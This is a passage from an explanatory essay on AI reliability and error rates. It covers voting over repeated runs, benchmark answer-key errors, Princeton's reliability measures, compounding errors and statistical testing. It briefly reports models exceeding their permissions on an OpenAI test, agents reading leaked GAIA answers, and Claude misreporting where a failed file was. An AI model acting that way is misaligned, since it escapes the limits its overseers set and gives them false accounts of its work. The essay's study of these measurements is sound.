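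An ordinary accuracy test, with one run per question, can't distinguish the two systems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how to distinguish them with repeated runs, by splitting the variance of a model's scores into a part from differences between questions and a part from differences between runs on the same question. Both systems have a total variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, but it comes entirely from differences between questions for Fixed and entirely from differences between runs for Scattered. Averaging over more runs reduces only the variance between runs.

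Real models fall in between, with a different e(x) for each input. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of votes on yes-or-no questions grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of inputs on which a single run is right less than half the time. Three votes reduce an error probability of 0.3 to about 0.22, but raise one of 0.7 to about 0.78. More votes push the first towards 0 and the second towards 1.

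In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Choosing the most common answer from 64 runs lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because accuracy improved greatly on a minority of questions. Both models got less than 40% of the questions right, so the harm is probably less common in models that answer more of their questions correctly.

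*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers from several sizes of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and sampled 15 more answers to each question. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but errors that all 15 samples repeated stayed about as common or increased slightly. The larger models' remaining errors were therefore more like Fixed's than Scattered's.

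Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the probability rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which left fewer problems where a vote among repeated answers could go wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and Althoubi does not claim that reasoning makes voting less useful overall.

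Two experiments with more recent models also found many repeated errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.4, traced paths through images and reported a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, although a great many wrong sequences were possible. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to emulate individual people's votes. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, so taking the majority of the runs could change very few votes.

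Agreement between runs is still some evidence that an answer is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that consistent behaviour in agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of actions, was associated with correct answers overall. This reversed on the hardest tasks, where graders marked 52 of 61 consistent cases wrong, though about 30% of those were not really consistent mistakes. The bookkeeper could catch a chance error by running her summary three times, but if the model misreads the double refund every time, three matching summaries would only make her more confident in the mistake.

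### Randomness and the Miller-Rabin test

Programs that generate encryption keys need very large primes, and many find them with the Miller-Rabin test, which uses random choices and can be wrong. To test an odd number n, the program halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d. It then picks a random number a between 2 and n − 2 and calculates the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n. If that remainder is neither 1 nor n − 1, the program repeatedly squares it and takes the remainder after dividing by n, up to k − 1 times in total, where k is the number of times it halved n − 1. The number n passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or any remainder is n − 1, and a prime always passes.

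If n is 221, which is 13 × 17, then n − 1 is 220, and halving that twice gives d = 55. If a is 137, the remainders are 188 and then 205. Neither is 220, so 221 can't be prime. If a is 174, the remainders are 47 and then 220, and 221 wrongly passes the test. Only four of the 218 possible values of a lead to this mistake.

Michael Rabin proved that for any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the possible values do. If the program picks a new random value in each of k rounds, a composite number passes them all with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. For twenty rounds that is less than one in a trillion. (This is the chance that a composite number passes. The chance that a number which has passed is composite also depends on how many of the candidates were prime.)

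Removing the randomness can make the test worse. A program that always used a = 2 would be deterministic, but it would accept 2,047, which is 23 × 89, as prime every time. Its e(x) would be 1 for that number and some others, whereas choosing a at random keeps e(x) small for every number.

Randomness, then, is not a reason to distrust language models, since some random software deserves trust and a deterministic language model can still err. But language models have no equivalent of Rabin's theorem. His bound holds for every number tested, and it guarantees that repeating the test lowers the chance of error. A language model's measured error rate is an average, and the probability of error e(x) on a particular input x might be 0.001 or 0.9.

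### The other proposed differences

A bookkeeper can specify exactly what the right total in a spreadsheet is, but not what the right summary is. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The prompt and the answer alone don't show that anything went wrong. This difference is one of degree, and it depends mostly on the task. If the bookkeeper asks a language model for the total, the specification is as short as it is for a spreadsheet. Conventional software can also have a poor specification, as Ariane 5's inertial reference system did. People give language models more of the vaguely specified tasks, partly because no other software can do them, and the error rate for such a task depends on who decides what counts as an error.

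The faulty formula stops at row 40. She can tell in advance that changing 40 to 100 will correct every month with up to 99 entries and leave the smaller months as they were. A language model has no such fault to find and repair. Its output depends on billions of numbers that also contribute to its other outputs, so a developer who retrains it to correct one answer can't list in advance which other answers will change.

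There are exceptions on both sides. Chacón Sartori (2025), in *Architectures of Error*, imagines a script that replaces a C++ command with a Python one throughout the training data. The model would keep making the same mistake in C++, and someone could trace the mistake to the script. Developers can also work around an error, such as by sending all sums to a calculator. And repairs to conventional software often go wrong, as Adams found at IBM. Even so, this difference comes closest to being one of kind, at least until developers can predict what else a change to a model will affect. It also affects trust in single outputs, because nobody can list the inputs that a language model will get wrong the way Microsoft can list the dates that Excel gets wrong.

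*Sensitivity to rewording.* "Which customers are late?" and "Who hasn't paid on time?" mean much the same to the bookkeeper, but they are different inputs, and e(x) may differ between them. The order of multiple-choice options can also matter. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%. Students ran that experiment and didn't record the exact model versions, so the figures are rough. Conventional programs can also be right for 10 and 12 and wrong for 11, so the difference is one of degree. Testers of a language model therefore have to sample different phrasings as well as different requests, and a good result for one phrasing is weaker evidence about another than the user probably assumes.

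Conventional software sometimes crashes or prints an error message, which warns the user. Language models rarely produce nonsense, so their errors are harder to notice. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title that was believable but wrong. This is also a difference of degree, because conventional software can produce wrong outputs that look normal, such as the bookkeeper's total that left out three entries and the Pentium's wrong quotients. The difference matters because a crash and a believable falsehood each count as one error in an error rate, but a user who doesn't check will notice only the crash.

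*Silent updates.* Magnus objected that an error rate for a chatbot goes out of date whenever the company changes the model. Hydari and Iqbal list the model version among the things that fixing the random seed doesn't control on a company's service. Companies announce some changes. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later, and its notes for Claude Haiku 5.5 list the kinds of request that will stop working. The notes don't list the questions that the new model answers differently, and probably couldn't.

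Being updated without the user's permission does little to distinguish language models from other software. Companies also update online accounting programs and web browsers without asking users, while anyone who downloads an open model can keep the same version for years. Whether a version can change without permission depends on whether the user or a company controls the copy. An update to a language model is harder to assess than most, but only because of the difference in repair, since nobody can say which inputs the update affects.

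### When a model writes the program

Instead of asking for a total each month, the bookkeeper could ask a language model to write the spreadsheet formula, as Fowler's advice allows. Suppose the model gets the range of rows wrong once in a hundred attempts. Which formula she gets depends on chance, but once she saves it, it is ordinary deterministic software. If it stops at row 40, the fault remains until someone changes the formula.

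How errors spread depends on whether firms share a formula. If 10,000 firms each ask a language model for their own, about 100 will get a faulty one. If one firm asks and the other 9,999 copy the result, there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that all do. The expected number of faulty spreadsheets is 100 in both cases.

Chacón Sartori argues that errors in model-written code have different causes from human errors, even when they look the same, and that people should check the code with those causes in mind. In his example, models from 2025 were asked to write a program that assigns tasks to several workers at once. They used the standard commands for keeping parallel processes apart but failed to keep the tasks in a consistent state. This is the same sort of weakness as the AWS race condition, and ordinary tests can easily miss it. A program's origin may therefore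 help testers decide where to look, but it makes no difference to e(x), because a formula that stops at row 40 gives the same totals whether a colleague or a model wrote it.

A saved program is also easier to check than a series of summaries. The bookkeeper can read the formula, try it on a month with 42 entries, and correct the range if the total is wrong. This takes a few minutes and covers every later month with the same spreadsheet layout, but each month's summary is a new output that she would have to check separately.

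## What the measured error rates show

The bookkeeper's argument holds only if a language model errs as rarely as conventional software. Researchers have published many error rates for both, but the rates rarely measure the same thing. She might read, for example, that ordinary programs contain a mistake in every hundred lines and that a language model gets 94% of its facts right. She can't work out from those two figures which system is more likely to give her a wrong number.

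### Lines, hours, answers and tasks

The most common measure of error in conventional software is faults per line of code. In *Understanding Error Rates in Software Engineering*, Horner and Symons (2019) reviewed about 100 papers from a leading engineering journal and found eleven that covered enough projects and kinds of mistake. Rates ran from 0.5 to 3 faults per hundred lines, with a typical average of one or two, and hardly changed between 1978 and 2018. Horner and Symons call these faults errors, but they are defects in code rather than wrong outputs. The figures are rough, because in the papers that reported how much projects differed, the spread was about as large as the average.

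In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Designers must meet this target, but it is not a measured error rate.

Tests of language models mostly measure the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right. GAIA is a set of questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. The October estimate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

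| Unit | Example | What it takes to get errors per output |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per line of code | 1 to 2 per hundred lines | How often users supply the inputs that each fault affects |
| Errors per hour | 1 catastrophic error per billion flight hours (a target) | The number of outputs per hour |
| Wrong answers per question | 37 per hundred (GPT-5.5 on GAIA) | Nothing, if each answer is one output |
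| Failed tasks | 54 per hundred (research tasks of two to four hours) | The number of outputs in a task, and how errors cluster |

Errors per hour and errors per output convert easily into each other. IBM converted the Pentium's error rate per division into one error every 24 days. An agent answering one GAIA question a minute at GPT-5.5's accuracy would give about 22 wrong answers an hour.

Faults per line can't be converted into an error rate without further information. A program of 10,000 lines with one fault per hundred lines has 100 faults. It errs about once in fifty years if they are all like the rarest faults in Adams's IBM data, but it is always wrong if just one of them affects every input. Horner ran a fault-finding tool on the Linux operating system, excluding its core, and the tool flagged about two statements in every hundred, yet roughly ten billion devices run or rely on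 Linux.

People trust ordinary programs despite a fault in every hundred lines, but this proves little because the figure doesn't show what error rate they accept. The figure also has no counterpart for a language model, whose errors come mostly from learned numbers rather than from lines of code.

To compare error rates fairly, researchers would run a program and a language model on the same inputs and count the wrong outputs of each. The gene-selection experiment with DESeq2 came close to this, but it used the conventional program's list as the correct answer, so it could count errors only for the language models.

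Even when two error rates share a unit, each applies to the particular inputs it was measured on. GPT-5.5's 37% is an average over 165 questions, each counted equally, a mix that matches no user's requests. Rabanser and colleagues note that reliability engineers normally define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They don't think anyone can yet calculate this for agents, because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. In terms of the earlier formula, a benchmark's error rate is based on the benchmark's own Q rather than the user's, which is unknown.

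### Statements and responses in one project

Leith's study of Claude measured error rates for both individual statements and whole responses in the same conversations, so the two rates can be compared. Over 25 working sessions, one user gave 678 instructions and Claude wrote a program for recovering data formats from Apple software. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, split the responses into 9,967 parts. Leith kept the 6,818 that appeared in conclusions, bold text or summary tables, where a reader is most likely to look.

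Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol then separately graded about 3,900 of these. They could rerun code, search the project's history and, for a diagnosis or a proposed fix, see what happened afterwards. Claude's grades were:

| Kind of statement | Accurate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports or verifies a fact | 94.3% | 93.3–95.2% |
| Explains how existing code works | 91.1% | 88.0–93.5% |
| Diagnoses the cause of a problem | 89.3% | 85.3–92.3% |
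| Proposes a fix | 79.4% | 76.2–82.2% |

The figure for fixes understates Claude's accuracy. It counts 107 proposals as inaccurate because the user didn't adopt them, sometimes for reasons such as cost. Without those proposals, accuracy was 93.4%.

With fixes excluded, 23.0% of responses contained at least one error by Claude's grading and 21.6% by GPT-5.6 Sol's. Around 8% contained two or more. The true share of responses with errors may be higher, because the graders checked only slightly more than half of the selected statements and could have skipped a response's only error.

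Some of these errors were small. Claude wrote that a program called four functions "millions of times", 33 seconds after counting fewer than 300,000 calls to each. Others could waste hours of a user's time. In one case, every attempt to create a file had silently failed, but when the user couldn't find it, Claude said the file was in Claude's own separate workspace.

A person checked 400 of the grades and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the kind of statement, so the use of AI graders is probably not a serious problem here. A bigger problem is that the study covers only one user, one unusual project and one company's models.

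Leith also looked at code that Claude wrote and then corrected. In 15 of 105 episodes of code writing (14.3%), Claude's own tests caught a real mistake before Claude saved the work to the project's permanent history. Eight mistakes were in the tests themselves and four were in the program. In the other three cases, Claude had changed something correctly but forgotten to update a test that depended on it. A count of faults per line in the finished program would leave out all 15, just as it leaves out typos that a human programmer fixes within a minute.

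### Errors in the answer key

The answer keys of published tests often contain errors. Suppose 2% of a test's answer key is wrong, and a model that answers those questions correctly always loses the mark. A model that errs once in a thousand questions would score about 97.9%. One that errs once in ten thousand would score about 98.0%, as would one that never errs. Adding more questions of the same quality wouldn't widen these gaps, because the share of errors in the key would stay the same.

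In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen popular tests to find out how much bad questions mattered. Developers had largely stopped using many of these tests because models scored around 95% and people blamed the remaining errors on bad questions. Vendrow and colleagues gave every question to several models and inspected by hand each one that any model got wrong. They corrected mistakes in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

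Researchers who checked fifteen tests for faulty questions removed 26 of 300 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of these began with ten cattle stalls and later had twenty. They also removed 193 of 750 questions from three reading tests. On most of the fifteen tests, faulty questions and incorrect answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. The researchers' method can't detect a faulty question if every model gives the expected answer, so some probably remained.

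But the models also made real errors, and on most of the cleaned tests no model answered every question correctly. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, wrongly took "it" to be the pen. On questions about which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

Those were the leading models of January 2025, and their mistakes over pens and coffee are poor evidence about the models people use now. Errors in answer keys have been a more lasting problem. τ-bench tests agents on customer service tasks, such as changing a simulated airline passenger's booking. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier check had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. The agents' accuracy rose significantly on the smaller set. Their confidence also looked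 more justified, because correct answers they were sure of were no longer marked wrong.

Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate a score. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, reports that agents taking the GAIA test had access to a folder containing the correct answers. Some agents also visited websites that hosted copies of the test. The team blocked access to both before producing its final results.

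### Princeton's four dimensions

The Princeton study set out to measure what an accuracy score leaves out. Rabanser and colleagues use the word "reliability" for this, so in their sense an agent can be fairly reliable and still wrong most of the time. They divide it into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them:

- *Consistency*: whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same.
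- *Robustness*: whether accuracy holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- *Predictability*: whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success.
- *Safety*: how often the agent breaks a rule, such as by refunding too much, and how serious the results are.

For outcome consistency, they run a task several times and take p, the share of runs that succeed. The score for that task is

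outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest at ¼, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². With five runs, an agent scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

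This score distinguishes between systems like the previous section's Fixed and Scattered, but less well as errors become rare. At 80% accuracy, a system that always fails on the same inputs scores 1, and one that fails at random on every input scores 0.36, given enough runs. At 99% accuracy, the scores are 1 and 0.96. Yet taking a majority of three runs made Scattered's errors about thirty times rarer and did not reduce Fixed's errors.

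The score is also biased upward when there are only five runs. An agent that succeeds half the time by chance should get 0, but it would average 0.2 because some sets of five agree by luck. The team's first formula scored tasks too low, giving 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Four readers independently noticed this, and the team corrected it for the final version.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA and on the 26 airline tasks. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where they could set it. In further runs they reworded each request five ways, made 20% of calls to outside tools fail, and changed the format of dates and data fields. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. An older model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

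The researchers found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of new models, while the overall reliability score improved only a little. The improvement was moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed when repeating a task they had already solved, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools. Rewording a request had a larger effect, reducing the agents' accuracy by 4% to 24% on Princeton's tracker. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

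An agent can score high on consistency by failing the same tasks every time. The tracker's least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly because of such repeated failures, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55.

Whether reliability improves "only a little" also depends partly on the scale. Between the agents with the lowest and highest overall scores, reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87, which looks small next to the rise in accuracy from 16.7% to 74.6%. But the distance from a perfect reliability score falls by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the share of failed tasks falls by 70%. Reliability still improves less than accuracy on this measure, but the gap is smaller than it looks from the raw scores.

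One objection to scoring reliability separately is that sufficiently capable models would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current agents are far from perfect. Under their formula, an agent with overall accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)² for outcome consistency, given enough runs. That minimum rises from 0.36 at 80% accuracy to 0.81 at 95% and 0.996 at 99.9%. The separate score therefore adds information for the agents they tested, but it would add very little for a system as accurate as the bookkeeper hopes.

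The study also used only two benchmarks, with one surrounding program for each. The newest model it tested dates from May 2026, so the results can't show whether later models are more consistent.

### What an average leaves out

GPT-5.5 got 62.8% of the GAIA questions right. Its accuracy on the airline tasks was 79.5%, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The tracker's main table shows the average of the two, 71.1%, which is more than eight percentage points away from the model's accuracy on either kind of task.

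OpenAI's figures for its own agents vary much more. EconoTimes gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring models during training and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Suppose two teams use these agents for nothing else. The first asks for monitoring nine times out of ten, and the second asks for code nine times out of ten. Their success rates are:

- First team: 0.9 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.74
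- Second team: 0.1 × 0.79 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30

The first team would call the agents fairly dependable, while the second would probably stop using them, and both judgments would fit their experience. The same effect gave the historian an error rate 500 times the bookkeeper's on Excel's dates. An average over all of OpenAI's tasks would not describe either team's experience, and it would change if researchers just gave the agents more of the easy work.

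A task can count as failed even when the output isn't wrong. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's 25% estimate as agents failing 75% of such coding tasks, but the estimate covers only tasks completed without human intervention. An agent that stopped to ask a sensible question and then finished the job would count as failing, as would one that produced useless code. Someone deciding whether to trust an output needs to know how often agents present wrong work as finished, and that rate could be much lower than 75%.

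### Errors over many steps

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step is right with probability r, independently of the others, and nobody corrects any errors, then all n steps are right with probability rⁿ. If r is 99.9%, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
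| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly, an agent must average no more than about one error per 100,000 steps. The same calculation applies to conventional programs, but they run far more steps, since a processor carries out billions of operations a second. A processor would therefore be useless at an error rate that seems tiny for a language model's answers.

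Both assumptions matter a great deal. At an average of one error per thousand steps, the 37% success rate for 1,000-step tasks holds only if errors are independent. If errors came at perfectly regular intervals, every task would contain exactly one, and no task would succeed. If every step were wrong in one task out of a thousand and the rest had no errors, 99.9% of tasks would succeed.

Leith's figures show a milder version of this. Claude's grading found 210 errors in 3,187 statements, or 6.6%, excluding proposed fixes. The 678 responses averaged 4.7 statements each. If every response had that many statements and errors were independent, about 27% of responses would contain an error. The measured share was lower, at 23%, because some responses contained several errors and statements were concentrated in the long responses.

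Correcting errors can make an even bigger difference. If an agent makes one error per 1,000 steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, one uncorrected error remains per 10,000 steps. Its chance of finishing 1,000 steps with no error left then rises from 37% to 90%. Tests helped with this kind of correction when they caught Claude's fifteen coding mistakes.

OpenAI's estimates cover tasks of different lengths, so they allow a rough check on the whole calculation. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If a task twice as long were two such tasks in a row, with independent chances of success, the agents should have completed 0.46², or 21%, of tasks that would take four to eight hours. EconoTimes gives OpenAI's estimate for those tasks as 35%. In March the same method would have predicted 5%, and the estimate was 13%.

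The gap may exist because agents repair some of their own errors. Some tasks may also be too hard for them at any length, while others, such as watching a training run, take many hours without becoming harder. Researchers may also give agents only the long tasks they expect them to complete. The two success rates don't show which explanation is right, but they show that multiplying a short task's success rate by itself can badly underestimate how often an agent completes a long one.

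## How much testing a low error rate needs

An agent that makes one error per 100,000 steps has a 90% chance of getting through a 10,000-step test without an error. But an agent with ten times that error rate would also get through it 37% of the time. Testers have to work out which error rates an error-free test rules out before they call an agent reliable.

### Testing without errors

Suppose a system errs with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. Its chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers look for the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

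(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and n is about 4.6/p. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the exact number as 4,602 clean trials for an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

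| Error rate below | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The international safety standard IEC 61508 uses the same numbers. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reprint them in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* but think engineers should rarely apply them to software.

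"95% confidence" here means that a system at or above the stated error rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the error rate is low. If a company tested 1,000 systems that each err once in 1,000 trials on average, about 50 would pass a test of 3,000 trials.

Testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to support an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If they see one error, they can still support that rate, but they need about 4,700 trials in total.

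The same arithmetic applies to a reported error rate of zero. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. This is a large improvement, but the true rate could still be as high as 3% if the test found no failures in 100 cases, or 0.3% if it found none in 1,000.

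Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can be hard to establish. Bishop and colleagues describe how Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor whose main protection system ran on software, was licensed in the early 1990s. The original requirement was at most one failure per 10,000 demands, or occasions when the system has to act. Industry experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. Regulators accepted the software based on how its makers had built and analysed it. Testers didn't run enough realistic trials to support the 1 in 1,000 figure until after the reactor had its licence.

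### What a clean record predicts

If a system has run for a year without an error, the bookkeeper might ask how likely it is to run for another year without one.

Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability for each possible error rate (the *prior*) and revises it in the light of the evidence (giving the *posterior*). Let λ be the number of errors per hour, so that the chance of running for a time t₀ without an error is exp(−λt₀). Someone with no idea what λ is might treat all its values as equally plausible. After a clean run of length t₀, Bayes' theorem gives λ the probability density t₀ exp(−λt₀). The chance of lasting a further time t is then an average over all values of λ:

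∫ exp(−λt) · t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is exactly ½, so a system with one clean year behind it has an even chance of another. For a 95% chance, it would need a record of 19 clean years.

A similar formula applies to separate outputs. If every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after n correct outputs the chance that the next m are also correct is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A bookkeeper who has read 12 correct summaries would give the next one a 93% chance of being correct and the next 12 a 52% chance of all being correct.

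Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since people nearly always know something about how a program was made. They chose it because a more common way of representing ignorance gives no usable prediction when a test has found no errors. But they also show that knowledge helps less than one might hope. In one of their examples, an observer wants to have even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, after a test of only 1,000 hours with no failures. The observer has to give it a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test, which then adds four percentage points.

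Bishop and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which an engineer is already 99% sure that a program errs less than once in 2,000 trials, but can't say anything more exact. They use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which takes the most pessimistic prior that fits what the engineer has said. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the program always errs, so the chance of an error on the next trial could be just over 1%. Fifty clean trials rule out a program that always errs, and reduce the worst case to 0.057%, only slightly above 1 in 2,000. So a short test can be very useful to someone who already has good reasons for confidence, though fifty trials alone could never have made the engineer 99% sure.

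### A million years of testing

Aviation has the most demanding targets. If flight software may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it must average at least ten billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculate that at that rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten. A failure-free test would have to run three times as long as the average wait to support the target with 95% confidence.

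They also describe an exception. Flight software receives new data about ten times a second, so it has 360,000 chances to err during a ten-hour flight. A program that receives one input an hour has only ten chances, and can meet the same target with a much higher error rate per input. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, instead of waiting for it to arise in use, the average wait for one error falls dramatically:

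| Inputs received in use | Average test time until one error |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli were not optimistic about this exception. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers must also check each answer, which often takes much longer than running the program.

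### Testing language models in parallel

The bookkeeper's summaries look like a good example of output that a user needs only occasionally but testers can generate quickly. She asks for one a month, so she would need 383 years to collect 4,600. A developer with enough ledgers could send thousands of requests at once and probably have all the summaries the same day.

The computing is affordable too. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the average cost per task on a broad set of benchmarks as $4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, and $1.01 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Running 4,600 tasks would therefore cost about $18,400 with Astra and $4,600 with Sol. The 460,000 tasks needed for a rate below 1 in 100,000 would cost about $1.8 million with Astra. A one-page summary should cost far less than a benchmark task. Astra's list price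 is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so summarizing a 5,000-token ledger in 1,000 tokens costs 8 cents, and 4,600 such summaries cost $368, before the cost of any reasoning tokens.

Language models have mostly removed the delay that Butler and Finelli calculated, but the answers still have to be graded. Checking one summary against its ledger takes most of an hour, so checking 4,600 would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. Checking enough to support an error rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 250 years.

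A developer could have another model do the grading, as Leith did, but the grader's errors would then limit how low an error rate the test could measure. The person who rechecked Leith's grades disagreed with at least 2% of them, which is twenty times the error rate in a test for 1 error in 1,000.

A grader's missed errors are a worse problem than its false alarms, because nobody has a reason to recheck the summaries it passes. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct summaries, a flawless model would appear to make 92 errors in 4,600, and a person could recheck those in two or three weeks. But if the grader misses half of all errors, 4,600 clean trials support a rate below 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it always misses one kind of error, such as leaving out a late-paying customer, no number of clean trials is evidence about errors of that kind.

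Grading takes little effort when an ordinary program can work out the right answer, but in those cases the bookkeeper could usually use that program instead.

### Trials that aren't independent

Someone short of ledgers might take 46 of them and run the model 100 times on each. This amounts to 4,600 trials if the model errs by chance, equally often on every ledger. But if it always succeeds on some ledgers and always errs on others, the test amounts to only 46 trials, and a test with no errors supports an error rate below about 10%. Since larger models tend to repeat their errors, it is probably safer to count 46 trials.

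Daniels and Tudor give examples of the same problem in conventional software. A program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit number works 65,535 times, then goes wrong when the counter returns to zero. After those 65,535 runs, a tester could conclude with 99% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 14,000, but the next run is certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without an error, then fails on 29 February 2020.

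Defenders of statistical testing can reply that the input x includes the program's internal state and the date, so these tests never sampled the inputs that mattered. That seems correct, but it helps testers only with the kinds of state they know about. Daniels and Tudor also point out that running a million copies for an hour each is different from running one copy for a million hours. This limits parallel testing of language models, because an agent that works for days builds up a long record of its earlier steps, and thousands of short tests reveal little about how it behaves with such a record in its input.

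Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out what testers should conclude if they think their trials are probably independent but aren't sure. In their model, errors can come in clusters. In the extreme case, every trial has the same result as the first, so later trials add no information. A system with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would then pass a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

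They apply conservative Bayesian inference to testers who have a small doubt of this kind. As clean trials accumulate, the testers' worst-case confidence that the error rate is low rises, reaches a maximum, and then falls towards zero. A simplified case with three possibilities makes this less mysterious:

| Possibility | Before testing | After 5,000 clean trials | After 100,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
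| Error rate of 1 in 20,000, independent trials | 45% | 87% | 6% |
| Error rate of 1 in 1,000, independent trials | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| High error rate that this test can't reveal | 5% | 12% | 94% |

The first 5,000 trials without an error nearly rule out the system that errs once in 1,000. But even the good system should make about five errors in 100,000 trials. If there are none, a faulty test is the more likely explanation. Salako and Zhao mention that the test inputs may be unusually easy or the grader may be missing errors.

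The result depends on the assumption that every possible system sometimes makes errors. In preliminary results from Salako and Zhao, much of the effect disappears once testers allow that the program might have no faults, because a fault-free program would explain a long record without errors just as well.

### Tests that don't match use

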